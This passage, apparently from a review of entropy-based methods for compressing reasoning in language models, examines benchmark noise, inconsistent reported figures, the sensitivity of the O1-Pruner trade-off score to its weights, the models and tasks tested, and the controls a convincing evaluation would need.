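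Jiang and colleagues sampled 16 responses to every problem, and *Entropy Dynamics* ran each AIME set 16 times. Repeating the test this many times cuts the run-to-run error to at most 2.3 points. Their AIME 2024 baselines for the 7B model are 53.1% and 55.6%, a difference that run-to-run error could explain. *EntroCut* also used 16 runs and got a baseline of 55.8%. The outlying baselines of 43.3% and 63.3% come from papers that appear to have run the test once. More runs don't remove the error that comes from testing on only 30 problems, which are a small sample of competition mathematics.

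Training also adds noise, since the same recipe gives a different model each time. *ERR+* is unusual in reporting four training runs, but its figures are inconsistent. The best of four numbers can never be more than 1.5 standard deviations above their mean. With the reported mean of 66.1% and standard deviation of 0.61, the best run should score at most 67.0%, but the main table reports 68.4%. The main table's average length of 5,450 tokens is also too far from the four-run mean of 5,794, given a standard deviation of 84. The two sets of results must come from different runs or different tests, and the four-run mean is safer to rely on.

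### The trade-off score

To rank methods that differ in both length and accuracy, Xiong and colleagues use a trade-off score from the O1-Pruner paper:

$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{\text{base}} - L}{L_{\text{base}}} + 5\cdot\frac{A - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{base}}}$$

where $L$ is average length, $A$ is accuracy and "base" marks the untrained model. The first term is the share of tokens saved and the second is the relative change in accuracy, which counts five times as much.

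On the 7B DeepSeek model, the baseline reached 58.1% accuracy with 8,500 tokens. PEAR reached 69.8% with 5,100, so its score is 0.40 for the reduction in length plus 5 × 0.201 = 1.01 for the relative gain in accuracy, a total of 1.41. The Entropy Trend Reward reached 68.0% with 2,750, so its score is 0.68 + 0.85 = 1.53.

The order depends on the weight. The Entropy Trend Reward leads for any weight below about 9, and PEAR leads above that:

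| Weight on accuracy | PEAR | Entropy Trend Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 1.53 |
| 10 | 2.41 | 2.38 |

Other rankings are more sensitive to the weight on accuracy. On Qwen3-8B, the Entropy Trend Reward beats O1-Pruner by 0.77 to 0.70, but O1-Pruner would lead at any weight below about 3.3, because it saves more tokens and gains less accuracy. The weight of 5 reflects a preference for accuracy over length. Someone running a model on millions of easy questions could reasonably choose a lower weight, and someone who needs correct answers to a few hard questions could choose a higher one.

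The score is also less stable than a reader might assume from its two decimal places. With a baseline accuracy of 58.1%, gaining one point of average accuracy raises the score as much as cutting the length by 8.6%. One AIME problem changes the four-benchmark average by 0.83 points and the score by 0.07. If the model trained with the Entropy Trend Reward had solved two fewer AIME problems, PEAR would have ranked first.

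The accuracy term is relative to the baseline, so a weak baseline inflates it. Replacing the GPQA baseline of 24.2% with the 38.4% from *Entropy Dynamics* would lower the Entropy Trend Reward's score from 1.53 to 1.19 and PEAR's from 1.41 to 1.06. A one-point accuracy gain adds 0.06 to the score when the baseline is 90% and 0.20 when it is 25%.

Xiong and colleagues' main table contains a misprint. In the PEAR row for Qwen3-4B, the column showing how much of the original length remains repeats O1-Pruner's figures. It lists 34% for PEAR on AMC 2023, but the token counts beside it give 79%. The scores use the correct lengths.

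### Which models and tasks the tests cover

Most of the models have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues tested entropy-sparing only on two DeepSeek models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and leave other model families and larger models to future work. *Entropy Dynamics* covers models with 4 to 14 billion. Xiong and colleagues limited their comparison with other methods to 8 billion because they lacked compute, but they also trained a 14B DeepSeek model with their own reward. That model saved 56% of its tokens, compared with 67% for the 7B model and 44% for the 1.5B model, so the saving did not rise or fall steadily with size.

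Apart from models used only for comparison, the largest models in this literature have about 120 billion parameters. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, which compared entropy with random deletion, included gpt-oss-120b, and so did Sharma and Chopra when they tested a stopping rule. Neither group trained the model. Zeng and colleagues ran several closed and very large open models from 2025 and 2026, but only to compare them with their own small ones.

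It's hard to predict how many tokens stronger models would save. In *Entropy Dynamics*, stopping early saved 20% of the 7B DeepSeek model's tokens on difficult AIME problems and less on the two Qwen3 models, which the researchers take to mean that better models waste less on hard questions. But Huang and colleagues found that PEAR saved more on larger models. Providers have probably also trained their 2026 models to be brief, which would leave less padding to cut.

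Evidence outside mathematics and science questions is thin. On HumanEval, the Entropy Trend Reward cut Qwen3-4B's responses from 3,397 tokens to 1,839 and raised its score from 41.5% to 53.7%. The 41.5% baseline is suspiciously low, because DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, an older base model with no reasoning training, solved 48.1% of the same problems in the UnCert-CoT experiments. The test of Qwen3-4B probably failed to count some correct programs. The programming test in *Entropy Dynamics* requires the model to give the output of a program rather than write one. The same paper also tests its CUSUM rule on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The rule saved 12% of tokens there, and accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.1%.

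None of these papers tested an entropy-based method on complete agent tasks, and Zeng and colleagues leave code generation and agents to future work. The closest test is Wang and colleagues' trial of EAT on single tool calls. Savings on single calls may not carry over to complete tasks, because an agent that reasons less before an action may need more actions, and each one adds text the model has to read. The right measure for an agent would be the total computation used to finish the task.

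### What a convincing test would need

Most of the necessary controls exist somewhere in this literature, but no single paper has all of them.

- **A sound baseline.** The untrained model should get the sampling settings its developer recommends and a token limit that it rarely reaches. The paper should give the share of responses that hit the limit, before and after, and its baseline scores should roughly match those of other groups.
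- **The same training without entropy.** GRPO on correctness alone, with the same data, steps and learning rate, shows how much of the saving would have happened anyway. For a stopping rule, the counterpart is a fixed cut at the same average length.
- **A curve for each method.** Researchers can vary the strength of an entropy reward and of a plain length penalty, then compare accuracy at equal length. A "be concise" prompt belongs on the same plot, since it costs nothing to try.
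- **Random choices of the same size.** If a method penalises or deletes high-entropy tokens, another version should do the same to randomly chosen ones, with its strength adjusted until the responses are equally long.
- **Enough problems and several training runs.** If two models disagree on 8% of problems, measuring the difference between them to within half a point (one standard error) takes about 3,200 problems. AIME, AMC, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond together have 768. The headline figure should be the mean over training runs.
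- **Settings fixed in advance.** Thresholds, momentum values and checkpoints should come from separate questions, because choosing them on the test benchmarks favours whichever method had the most tuning.
- **The full cost.** For a stopping rule, the token count should include its trial answers and any text that the software has to send again.
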